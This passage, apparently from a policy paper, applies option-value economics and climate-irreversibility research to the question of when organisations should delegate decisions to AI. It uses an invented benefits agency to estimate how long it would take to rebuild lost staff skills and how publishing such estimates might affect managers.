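1. a dated list of the kinds of decision it has handed to AI, with the share that an officer still works through independently;
2. the number of people who can do each kind of work, their ages, and how many leave each year;
3. results of unaided tests from before the handover and from every year since;
4. the length of training, the share of trainees who drop out, and how many trainees each officer can supervise;
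5. the amount of work that could not wait if the AI disappeared;
6. files that explain how officers reached past decisions, because new trainees will have to learn from them.

Most employers already have the staff numbers and could estimate the training figures from past years. Financial firms in the European Union could base the list of delegated decisions on the register of all ICT contracts they keep under DORA, from which they report new contracts to their supervisors at least once a year. The register would need to record which decisions a service makes as well as which company supplies it.

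The test results are the hardest to get. An organisation that did not test its staff before delegating work to AI can never recover that baseline, although it could test people who have only recently started working with AI as a rough substitute. Staff may also refuse the tests or cheat if they think managers will use the results to decide whom to dismiss. To get honest results, an agency could collect them anonymously and report only the share of staff who pass.

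Adding up the accounts of separate organisations would give the wrong answer for a whole society. Imagine ten benefits agencies in the same position as the first. In year 6 each has 53 officers and plans to reach 60 by hiring seven experienced ones from the others. Each plan works on its own, but together the agencies have about 530 officers and need 600. A regulator that collected the records of all ten could see the shortage in year 3 and then ask how many trainees the whole profession can teach.

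## What it is worth to be able to reverse

In year 3 the benefits agency can calculate that it will be short of officers in years 5 and 6, but it cannot tell from this whether handing the claims to AI was a mistake. If the AI decides claims well for the next 30 years, the agency may never need those officers and will have saved a lot of money. If the AI rejects thousands of valid claims, the managers will want to return the work to officers, and that will take years. When they delegated, the managers did not know which would happen, and they could have waited to find out.

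Economists learned to value that kind of waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked when it makes sense to destroy a natural area whose worth nobody yet knows. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. If the planners keep the forest and later learn that few people care about it, they can still build the road, but if they build first and then learn that the forest was precious, they cannot get it back. Because the planners will know more when they make the final choice, keeping the forest for now is worth more than the forest seems to be worth today, and the difference is called the quasi-option value.

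### Delegate now or wait

Suppose an organisation earns 10 (in millions of dollars, say) by delegating a kind of decision to AI now. Later it finds out whether delegating was good, which brings another 20, or bad, which costs 30. The two outcomes are equally likely. If it cannot undo the delegation, it can expect

10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = 5

That is better than the zero it would get by never delegating, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour going ahead. But the organisation could also wait and learn from others that delegated earlier. It would give up the first 10, then delegate only if the news was good, and could expect

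½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10

Now suppose it can undo the delegation at a loss of c. If the news is bad, it loses c instead of 30, so delegating now is worth 20 − c/2. That is better than waiting whenever c is below 20.

| Cost of undoing | Delegate now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 or more | 5 | 10 |

More generally, delegating now is better if

G > q × c

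G is what the organisation earns by starting early, q is the chance of bad news, and c is the cost of undoing the delegation or of living with it, whichever is lower. The 20 from good news does not appear because an organisation that waits still collects it. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calls this the bad-news principle and traces it to Ben Bernanke's 1983 work. So predictions of how well AI might turn out are not a reason to delegate irreversibly today, unless organisations that wait would miss part of the benefit.

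Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. Without learning, the organisation would later face an even bet between +20 and −30 and would turn it down, so waiting would be worth nothing. With learning, waiting is worth 10, so the quasi-option value is also 10. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the best choice open to someone who has to decide today. That choice is worth 5, which leaves a quasi-option value of 5.

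Traeger's rule is to go ahead only if the project's ordinary net value exceeds his quasi-option value plus what a later start would be worth without learning. Here the net value is 5, which is less than 10 plus 0, so the organisation should wait. If its managers compared that net value with the other measure, also 5, they would wrongly conclude that going ahead and waiting were equally good.

Estimates of quasi-option value from real decisions are rare. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In another study, researchers asked 158 people what they would pay for cleaner water in an Iowa lake. To give up a year of learning before deciding, people wanted compensation worth more than 75% of the total they would pay.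 The sample was small, and two such different results give little idea of what to expect for AI.

### What an estimate of reversal cost can settle

The value of c can determine whether an organisation should delegate now or wait. The organisation can estimate c from staff records and unaided tests, much as researchers estimate the cost of closing a coal plant early. A rough estimate can be enough. If managers put c between 8 and 14, they should delegate now, and if they put it between 24 and 40, they should wait. A range of 12 to 28 would not settle the question, so they would benefit from a more precise estimate.

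The estimate also has to include the harm done while people are still rebuilding. Suppose the loss of 30 builds up evenly over ten years, at 3 a year. An organisation that needs four years to take the work back loses 12, so c stays below 20 only if retraining costs less than 8. If it needs seven years, it loses 21, and waiting would have been better even if retraining were free. The benefits agency's reversal time also grows by three years if its managers wait from year 3 to year 6.

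The calculation also shows how much an organisation should pay to keep delegation easy to reverse. Suppose that keeping its training programme running would lower its cost of undoing from 30 to 8. Delegating now would then be worth 16. Managers who would otherwise have waited should pay up to 6 for the programme, and those who would otherwise have delegated for good should pay up to 11. The agency's managers closed their training programme without making this comparison. The saving on training is easy to see in a budget, but the higher cost of reversal doesn't appear there.

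### Waiting that teaches nothing

If the organisation learned nothing while it waited, it would give up the first 10 and then turn down the same poor bet. According to the OECD, delay is worthwhile only if someone can resolve the uncertainty.

Partial learning may also be too little to justify waiting. Suppose the evidence that arrives during the wait points the right way with probability r. Half the time it is favourable, in which case the organisation delegates and expects to gain 20r − 30(1 − r). Waiting is therefore worth ½ × (50r − 30), which exceeds 5 only if r is above 0.8. The studies of doctors who used AI for colonoscopies would hardly justify that much confidence in either direction, although one of them covered three years. A manager who wants to wait for evidence should be able to say which study or test will supply it, and when.

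Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, think that even people who doubt that emissions cause warming should prefer to cut them. These sceptics often want to postpone cuts until the cause is clear, but a cut would help to show the cause, because researchers could see whether the warming responded. Raising emissions would also be informative, although nobody could take the extra gas back. Pindyck, however, cites a 1999 study by Kelly and Kolstad in which the chance to learn can justify higher emissions now, because a stronger signal is easier to detect.

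For AI, the reversible experiment is a pilot. In the invented example, an organisation that delegates a tenth of the work earns 1 now. If the news is good, it expands and gets 20. If the news is bad, it loses 3, even if it can undo nothing. It can expect

1 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 3 = 9.5

This is almost as much as waiting would bring, and the organisation does not have to rely on others' experience. The figure is based on the assumption that the organisation would learn as much from a tenth of the work as from all of it, which is doubtful for slow effects such as a shortage of trained people.

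*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares the same three choices in a mathematical model. A firm that deploys AI fully pays a large, unrecoverable cost and earns money at once, but it benefits from only part of the later improvement in AI because it has built its work around today's system. A firm that waits can choose later with better information, but its own ability to use AI stays where it is. A pilot costs less than full deployment and raises that ability. More uncertainty about the future of AI makes waiting and piloting more attractive, because a firm that has not committed can still decline to deploy AI if it disappoints. Uncertainty does not raise the value of full deployment, which depends only on the average outcome. A pilot beats waiting exactly when the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

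The model also has a less obvious result, that faster progress in AI can be a reason to hold back. Progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying whenever

ρ < P × k/(k + d)

ρ is the share of later improvement that an installed system captures, P the chance that deploying later will pay, k the firm's present ability to use AI, and d what it would learn by deploying now. If P is 90% and deploying would raise the firm's ability by a quarter, faster progress favours waiting unless the installed system captures more than 72% of the improvement.

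Tewari works at a venture capital firm, but the model isn't biased towards buying early. Its weakness here is that d can never be negative. In the model, deployment only adds to what the firm can do, and every officer who retires has a successor. The only loss it counts is the cost of installing the system. The model therefore makes full deployment look more attractive than it is for work that people may need to take back.

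### Irreversible on both sides

Climate economists had difficulty applying quasi-option value to greenhouse gases. Emissions are hard to reverse, so the prospect of learning more seems to be a reason to emit less now. But power companies also cannot recover what they spend on cutting emissions. If the harm turns out to be small, they will have bought expensive equipment that nobody needed, which is a reason to spend less now. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analysed this tension. According to Pindyck's summary, the balance depends on how fast the gases leave the air compared with how fast the equipment wears out, and on how much good the cuts are likely to do.

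Several studies found that the equipment matters more. In a separate paper the same year, Kolstad added learning to a well-known model of the climate and the economy and found that only the money sunk in equipment affected the decision, so near-term policy should be less strict. Warming in the model was slow enough that people could always correct a mistake by emitting a little less later. Waiting was also the better choice in Pindyck's own models.

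The correction Kolstad relied on works less well for the sea, which keeps rising long after the temperature levels off. Pindyck also explained that irreversible emissions constrain a decision if people might one day want emissions below zero, a situation he found "hard to imagine" in practice. The path the United Nations Environment Programme now recommends depends on removing more greenhouse gas than people emit, so his condition is met, and the results from that period probably understate the case for early cuts.

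The possibility of catastrophe can also reverse the finding under certain conditions. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which a disaster might strike at any time. People should pollute less if the probability of disaster rises steeply with the amount of pollution, but more if pollution does not affect it, since restraint would not protect them. Pindyck concluded in 2006 that one could not tell from research whether to act quickly or slowly on warming.

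Even the basic claim that the prospect of learning justifies caution does not always hold. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the simplest model of warming does not meet the conditions economists had used to prove the claim. The claim may still hold for warming, but it needs another proof. The later paper *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the claim holds more widely than previously thought, but finds that it fails when people strongly dislike shifting consumption between periods.

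### The cost of holding back

Delegation to AI has the same two sides. If the benefits agency trains 18 people and the AI then works perfectly, the agency will have spent $3.6 million, and the trainees four years, on skills it did not need. The benefits lost by waiting cannot be recovered either. In the pooled trials, colonoscopy with AI found adenomas in 8 more patients in every 100 than colonoscopy without it. If that holds in ordinary practice, a hospital that waits three years for better evidence on doctors' skills will miss growths that AI would have helped it find, and some of the patients may develop cancer before their next examination.

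Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Calling delegation irreversible is therefore not enough to justify waiting, since an eager manager can say the same about the losses from waiting. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree and adds that delay can mean missing an opportunity. Comparing G with q × c quantifies both, since G is the loss from waiting and c measures how far a mistake can be undone.

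The answer also depends on how much the managers care about later years. Suppose a gain of 1 in the second period is worth only β to them today. Delegating irreversibly is then worth 10 − 5β and waiting is worth 10β, so waiting is better only if β is above two thirds. If the news takes ten years to arrive, a β of two thirds corresponds to a discount rate of about 4% a year, and managers who use a higher rate do better to delegate at once.

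Over a century the discount rate matters even more. Pindyck calculates that $100 received in 100 years is worth about $14 today at 2% a year and $2 at 4%. He also shows that uncertainty about the right rate raises the present value of distant benefits. If the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 10%, the $100 has an expected value today of about $50, the same as if the rate were certain to be 0.7%.

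Competition can lead firms to delegate to AI immediately even when they would all do better by waiting. Suppose two firms both face the invented choice and neither can undo its delegation. If both wait, each expects 10. But if only one delegates and AI proves good, that firm takes customers worth 12 from the other. The delegating firm expects 10 + ½ × 32 − ½ × 30 = 11, and the waiting firm expects ½ × 8 = 4. If both delegate, each expects 5. Each firm does better by delegating whatever the other does, so both delegate and expect half of what they would if both waited. In Hila's model, firms fall into a similar trap because unchecked errors spread. In this example, the quality of the work plays no part, and the firms lose only the chance to learn before committing.

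The trap depends on the invented numbers. If the firm that waited could win customers when its rival's AI failed, a gain of more than 2 would make waiting worthwhile. Cheap reversal would also remove the trap. If each firm could undo its delegation at a cost of 8, each would expect 16 when both delegated, more than it would get by waiting. But both firms would get the bad news at the same time and try to hire the same few experienced people, so reversing could cost much more than either had estimated alone.

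## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The benefits agency's account gives clear answers, but its numbers are imaginary and its managers behave as the example requires. Real institutions may not resemble the sea closely enough for the method to work. The case for applying it to AI rests on five claims:

1. The effects of delegation arrive later than the decision to delegate.
2. People can estimate the effects still to come if they assume that delegation stops.
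3. The loss is a quantity that people can measure and add up.
4. Recovery takes longer than the loss did.
5. Organisations make better decisions when they publish the figure.

If all five are true, an organisation that delegates should report its commitment alongside the loss it can already observe. But any of them could be false. Without a lag, there would be nothing to estimate. If recovery were quick, managers could wait for a visible loss and then repair it. Publishing even an accurate figure would do harm if it made managers give up.

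### Does the loss really come later?

Climate scientists have already argued about how much of a delay is natural and how much is due to people. In *Committed climate warming*, Matthews and Weaver (2010) attributed future warming to social and economic causes, since temperatures would stop rising soon after carbon dioxide emissions stopped. They objected to the belief that the climate's slow response makes further warming inevitable.

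Their point fits AI but not sea level, since all the delays in the benefits agency are human. No law of physics makes the agency wait four years for a new officer. It could shorten the course, pay retired officers to return or simplify the rules for claims. A sceptic could therefore say that the agency's commitment is only a prediction that managers will be slow.

One reply on RealClimate to the argument about warming was that the kind of inertia hardly matters in practice, because the world will keep warming under every realistic scenario and people will have to adapt. That is right for someone who cannot influence the choice, such as a claimant who needs a decision next year, but it is bad advice for the managers, who could mistake their own reluctance for something they cannot change.

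Managers can tell the two apart by asking which losses would still occur if they changed their minds today and had unlimited money. Trainees cannot gain four years' experience of unusual claims in four months. If no other employer has trained officers to spare, the agency's shortage in years 5 and 6 would still happen. Supplier lock-in is different because money can often pay for a replacement system within months. The Polish colonoscopy study provides no evidence of a long lag either. The claim about delay is therefore well founded for occupations with long training but has little support elsewhere so far.

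### Forecasts that change the outcome

Predicting that an ice sheet will melt doesn't change how fast it melts, but predicting that a workforce will shrink may change how fast it shrinks. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences builds much of *Why do we need social singularity?* on this difference. He recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound.

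The benefits agency could cause something similar. Suppose it publishes its account in year 3, when it has 73 officers, and restarts training at once. At the old leaving rate of 10% a year, 53 officers remain in year 6. If the officers read the account as a sign that their profession is finished and 15% leave each year, only 45 remain. If the managers are alarmed and raise pay so that only 5% leave, about 62 remain and the shortage never happens. The range of 45 to 62 is much wider than the 50 to 57 the agency would have published.

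More broadly, Jedlička criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose influence over society. He examines the one by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many moderate harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that in both, feedback only makes matters worse, because losing some influence makes it easier to lose more and nobody pushes back effectively. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, but they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

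Jedlička says past societies reacted more strongly. English textile workers, the Luddites, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules on AI use through collective bargaining and a strike. He expects more resistance as AI spreads, because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong worker protections, the Chinese state can control deployment tightly, and the United States relies largely on voluntary rules.

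Jedlička proposes separating two events that writers usually treat as one. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI advances abruptly and transforms society. A social singularity, in his sense, is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold. The upheaval could come first and prevent the technological singularity, so predicting runaway AI could stop it from happening.

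This criticism weakens forecasts more than commitments. Kulveit and colleagues describe what could happen if present incentives continue, so a successful revolt would prove them wrong. A delegation commitment, however, describes what would follow if delegation stopped. If a revolt stopped delegation in year 3, the agency's assumption would be met, and it would still be short of officers two years later.

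Jedlička also leaves room for the account. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, and he thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest interrupts them. If that period lasted ten years, ten years' worth of trainees would already be missing when the unrest came. He does not turn his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios, so a reader learns that the future could branch in many ways but not how likely any branch is.

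His objection still weakens long-range estimates. Over four years, a report might change the rate at which officers leave by a few percentage points, but over forty years, laws, unions and professions can change too. Unlike ice, which eventually comes into balance with the temperature, institutions have no known equilibrium, so a longer horizon only makes estimates about them less certain.

### No warm period to check against

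Fox-Kemper and colleagues could check their long-run sea-level estimates against past warm periods. There is no close equivalent for AI lock-in, because no society has yet handed most of its decisions to machines, lost the ability to make them itself, and tried to regain it.

An organisation can test part of its account on its own past by taking its staff records up to 2016, applying the leaving rates and training intakes it knew then, and checking how well they predict its headcount in 2026. Grinsted and colleagues tested their sea-level model in the same way. The most useful cases would be past hiring freezes unrelated to AI, because a shortage of trainees affects later headcount in the same way whatever caused it.

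Such a test would show whether the staffing arithmetic is reliable, but not how fast skill fades with AI or what happens when an entire occupation delegates at once and nobody is left to recruit. Jedlička uses history only to illustrate recurring patterns and warns against drawing comfort from it. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that may be luck, and nobody has tried to escape one while sharing the world with machines more capable than people.

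In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) consider the indirect environmental effects of AI potentially irreversible but call any quantification uncertain, so they describe mechanisms and give case studies based on six interviews. Under the IPCC's guidance on precision, an account of society-wide loss of skill would also have to describe mechanisms and cases without quantifying the loss.

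### A machine that keeps improving

Unlike "no new emissions", "no further delegation" may change in meaning from year to year, because a supplier can replace the AI handling the same list of claims several times during the four years it takes to train an officer. A new version might handle unusual claims that the old one passed to people. The officers would then lose their remaining practice, even though the managers had not decided to delegate anything more. The agency can catch this by updating its record of delegated claims every month and treating each major change of model as a new act of delegation.

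Better AI could also change what counts as acceptable work. Suppose officers decide 90 out of every 100 claims correctly, the agency requires 85, and the AI gets 88 right at first and 97 a few years later. If the public comes to expect 95, unaided capacity drops from 73 officers to zero, although the officers are as skilled as before. To avoid this, the agency should keep the standard it used before the handover, just as sea-level scientists measure from a fixed baseline. It can report separately how far its officers fall behind the AI.

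A fixed standard doesn't settle whether people should care about a skill once a machine does it better. If AI decides claims better than officers ever did, a large commitment might mean only that people no longer need the skill, as with working out square roots by hand. Sea-level rise is different because almost nobody on a coast benefits from it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives one reason to keep such skills: people need them to contest the machine's decisions. It describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and repeatedly bypass it. Eventually people still have votes and formal authority, but no longer have the expertise or standing to challenge what AI decides. According to the paper, that inability makes the loss irreversible.

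The argument is weak for sums, which are easy to check. But if the agency decides 1,000 claims a month and the AI gets 97% right, 30 decisions a month are wrong, and someone has to recognise them when claimants complain. Reviewing those complaints takes far fewer people than deciding every claim. If the agency needed 20 officers for appeals instead of 60 for urgent claims, its last safe date for restarting training would move from about ten months after the handover to more than 11 years after it.

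Better AI therefore reduces how much capacity is worth keeping, sometimes drastically, but rarely to zero where mistakes harm people. Keeping 20 officers instead of 60 also relies on the service remaining available, because without it 20 officers could decide only a third of the urgent claims.

### What can and cannot be added up

In *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* (2013), Matthews and Solomon also argue against the misunderstanding that Matthews and Weaver attacked. Their argument relies on the finding that each tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so a government can add the emissions of cars to those of power plants and get a meaningful total. Delegated decisions have no such common unit. If a hospital lets AI book 10,000 appointments and read 50 cancer scans in a month, adding the two numbers doesn't give a meaningful total.

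Even within one kind of work, the amount of AI use is a poor measure of what people have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, notes that programmers who use AI to write all their code may still control what matters, and that many people would simply see the AI as doing valuable work for them. The post suggests supplementing usage figures with interviews, self-reports of whether people feel in control, and tests of whether they can predict how a system will behave.

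Power without understanding does not count for much either. If an AI gave someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, that person would gain little. According to the post, an artist who can carry out a particular vision has power over the result, while someone who prompts today's AI systems is closer to a curator choosing among things others made. A reader replied with the example of a piano, which lets composers write music they could never sing.

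The piano example is also a problem for unaided capacity as a measure. A composer who cannot work without a piano has a low unaided capacity but has gained power by relying on it. So a fall in unaided capacity measures how hard it would be to go back, and it amounts to a loss of control only if people also steer the AI badly while they use it. The agency therefore needs to measure how well people steer the AI as well, which it could do by planting wrong recommendations, a test the post also favours. Another reader warned that such tests mainly find the errors their designers expect and miss institutional failures, such as staff ignoring a problem for fear of liability or managers responding slowly to a reported one.

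Even when capacities have been measured, they cannot always be added together. Suppose that every disability claim needs both an officer's decision and a doctor's report. If the AI failed, the officers could decide 530 claims a month and the doctors could write 400 reports. The agency could then complete only 400 claims a month, and training more officers would not raise that number. Meltwater contributions, however, can be added, because a litre raises the average sea level by the same amount whether it comes from Greenland or the Andes.

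Reversal times cannot be added together either. If an agency needs four years to train new officers and ten to train new doctors, it needs ten years to train both at once. Reversal costs can be added because they are measured in money, as long as the organisations are not competing for the same few teachers. An accurate account for a whole country would therefore list occupations, each with its own shortage and recovery time.

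Sea-level accounting has a milder version of this problem. Warming is roughly proportional to total emissions, but ice loss is not, so Nauels and colleagues need a model to convert tonnes of emissions into metres of sea-level rise. They can do this because all meltwater ends up in the same ocean, whereas lost skills in medicine, law and engineering don't add to any shared total.

### Is the way back longer?

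The agency lost 27 officers in the three years before it restarted training. If it then takes the largest possible intake every year, it gets back to 100 officers only in year 12, so recovery takes nine years, three times as long as the neglect lasted.

The asymmetry between loss and recovery is less fixed here than it is for an ice sheet. If the agency could borrow instructors and start 40 trainees in each of the first two years, it would be back above 100 officers five years after the restart. It could not get there in under four years without shortening the course. Skills that people have only neglected might return within weeks, though the studies of doctors give no figure for this. The claim that recovery is slower is most likely to hold where training takes many years and the people leaving are the teachers.

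AI might speed up recovery by tutoring trainees, whereas the warming that melts a glacier cannot help rebuild it. If tutoring cut the course from four years to two, the agency's last safe date would move from ten months to nearly three years after the handover. But if the agency has to rebuild because its AI has failed or disappeared, it may lose the tutor too.

Owners and suppliers can also make dependence on AI take longer to reverse. Jedlička imagines a bloc of what he calls AI loyalists, made up of employees of AI companies, the firms that serve those companies, and entrepreneurs whose income depends on AI spreading further. They would have money, political influence and a common interest in defending dependence. No comparable group profits from the loss of an ice sheet and campaigns to prevent its recovery, although the fossil fuel industry profits from the emissions and campaigns to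 protect them.

If opponents held up the agency's new training programme from year 3 to year 5, the shortage would last five years instead of two. The managers should therefore add a line to the account for each year that a dispute might delay the programme.

Pressure could also come from the other side, as Jedlička expects movements against AI among people who lose jobs or independence to it. If such a movement forced the agency to switch its AI off in year 6, before any trainee had qualified, 53 officers would face a workload that needs 60. A commitment account would help both sides because it shows the earliest year people could safely take the work back.

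### What people do when they hear that a loss is locked in

The most worrying precedent is how policymakers used a 2010 US National Research Council report, which concluded that the warming so far was essentially irreversible over about 1,000 years. According to Climate Central (2013), they repeatedly cited this finding to justify delaying emissions cuts, as if warming would continue at the same pace whatever they did. Matthews and Solomon, who had both worked on the report, replied that past changes can be irreversible while future warming remains avoidable.

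Managers could misuse a delegation commitment the same way. A manager who reads that a shortage in years 5 and 6 is already certain might decide that restarting the training programme is pointless, but without the restart the shortage would never end.

*Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* describes several writers who think that cutting emissions can no longer succeed, or is very unlikely to, and who therefore want people to concentrate on adapting or at least give it equal weight. For the agency, the equivalent of adapting would be a contract with a second AI supplier. That is sensible protection against one supplier's failure, but a manager who chose it instead of training would make the dependence on AI permanent.

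Direct evidence on fatalism is mixed. In a survey experiment with 1,760 Americans, some participants read that climate change was happening faster than feared and might soon outpace people's ability to adapt. This lowered support for a major climate law among political independents. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that several studies during the pandemic linked fatalistic beliefs to weaker intentions to follow health advice. It suggests that bleak messages, or messages that the pandemic might last for years, could feed such beliefs. Many of these pandemic findings are associations, though, and people who dislike the advice may adopt fatalism as an excuse.

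Other experiments found hardly any effect. In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 851 adults in Norway about climate risk before and after they read a short text. Half read about climate tipping points, including abrupt change, irreversibility and the way one change can set off another. The other half read a text of similar length about climate change in general. The tipping-point text raised concern slightly more than the general one, but both effects were very small.

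One reason may be that the idea was unfamiliar. About half of the participants knew nothing about tipping points, and only 13% could give a correct example or feature. Of the 153 people who tried to describe one, 46 mentioned that the change could not easily be undone, which was the most common feature mentioned. Nadeau and colleagues suggest that limited reversibility could weaken people's belief that they can act and leave them feeling powerless. Their questions covered concern, seriousness and the need to act, so they could have missed a rise in powerlessness.

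They also cite an earlier experiment that compared forecasts of steady and abrupt warming and found no difference in how people judged the risk. That experiment did measure whether people felt able to make a difference, and those who read about abrupt change felt no less able. People who saw either forecast gave about €7 more to environmental groups than people who saw neither. The sample was mostly women and graduates who already took climate change seriously, so the results are a poor guide to how indifferent managers would respond.

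Fatalists seem to be a minority. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* sorted older people in England into five groups, and 11.1% fell into one that was aware of the risk but fatalistic. About 62% were engaged with the risk to some degree. Accepting a loss can also motivate people. *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement* cites research on activists, some of whom find hope in accepting that some damage has already happened.

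The subject of a message may matter more than how grim it is. PreventionWeb's *Sea level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities* reports an experiment in which maps of projected flooding made people living in exposed areas less concerned. Telling people how rising water would disrupt their commutes raised their estimate of the harm by 0.23 points on a four-point scale, although that forecast also referred to 2100. 2035 Initiative's *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, a policy brief on the same experiment, describes the response to the maps as a backlash.

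A chart of officer numbers resembles the map, and a statement that urgent claims would wait three months if the AI failed resembles the commute. The experiment suggests that the agency should lead with the waiting time. It should also show the futures with and without restarted training side by side, so that readers see what they can still change. That advice is an extrapolation from climate to a different subject and audience. No one seems to have tested how managers respond to a delegation commitment, but a researcher could easily give two groups the same account in different wordings and compare their votes on reopening the training programme.

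Some scientists want to replace the climate term "tipping points" with "potential surprises" because they think the older phrase encourages fear and defeatism, as EHN's *Scientists question if 'tipping points' help or hinder climate action* reports. Calling an AI outcome "locked in" carries the same risk. "Will happen even if we restart training today" is longer but harder to misread.

Saying nothing also has a downside. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes the habit of attending to minor issues that are easy to see while neglecting serious ones that are not. A shortage that is two years away while the payroll still looks healthy is one such serious issue. The modest effects in most of the experiments make it unlikely that publishing would cause widespread despair. They also give little reason to think that publishing a number would be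 enough to persuade managers who do not want to act.

### How much damage each objection does

The table ranks the objections from the most to the least damaging.

| Objection | Severity | What it means for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of decision have no common unit | Fatal to a single total for society | List occupations separately |
| No earlier case resembles society-wide delegation | Fatal to numerical estimates on that scale, for now | Describe mechanisms and direction only |
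| People react to forecasts | Fatal over decades, modest over a few years | Keep the horizon near one training period |
| Better AI may make the skill unimportant | Narrows the use | Cover work that people may need to contest or take back |
| Some losses come at once or reverse quickly | Narrows the use | Concentrate on occupations with long training |
| Those who profit may resist reversal | Narrows the use | Treat the commitment as a minimum |
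| The AI keeps changing | A better measure answers most of it | Fix the standard and log each new model |
| Use of AI is not loss of control | A better measure answers it | Test people without the AI, and test their oversight of it |
| "Locked in" may breed fatalism | Better wording probably answers it | Show what can still change |

Where to rank the objection that the skill may become unimportant depends heavily on what a person expects from AI. Someone who thinks AI will soon be reliable, permanently available and easy to correct would put it at the top of the table, because nobody would need a plan for recovering the skill. Someone who doubts any of those three things would put it lower. The middle seems fairest, because an organisation cannot yet verify that AI will be permanently available, and can check whether it is easy to correct only while it still has people who know the work.

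None of the objections rules out an account for one occupation over the next few years. Such an account needs no unit shared with other kinds of work, and its arithmetic can be tested against staff records. Its weakest input is the estimate of skill loss.
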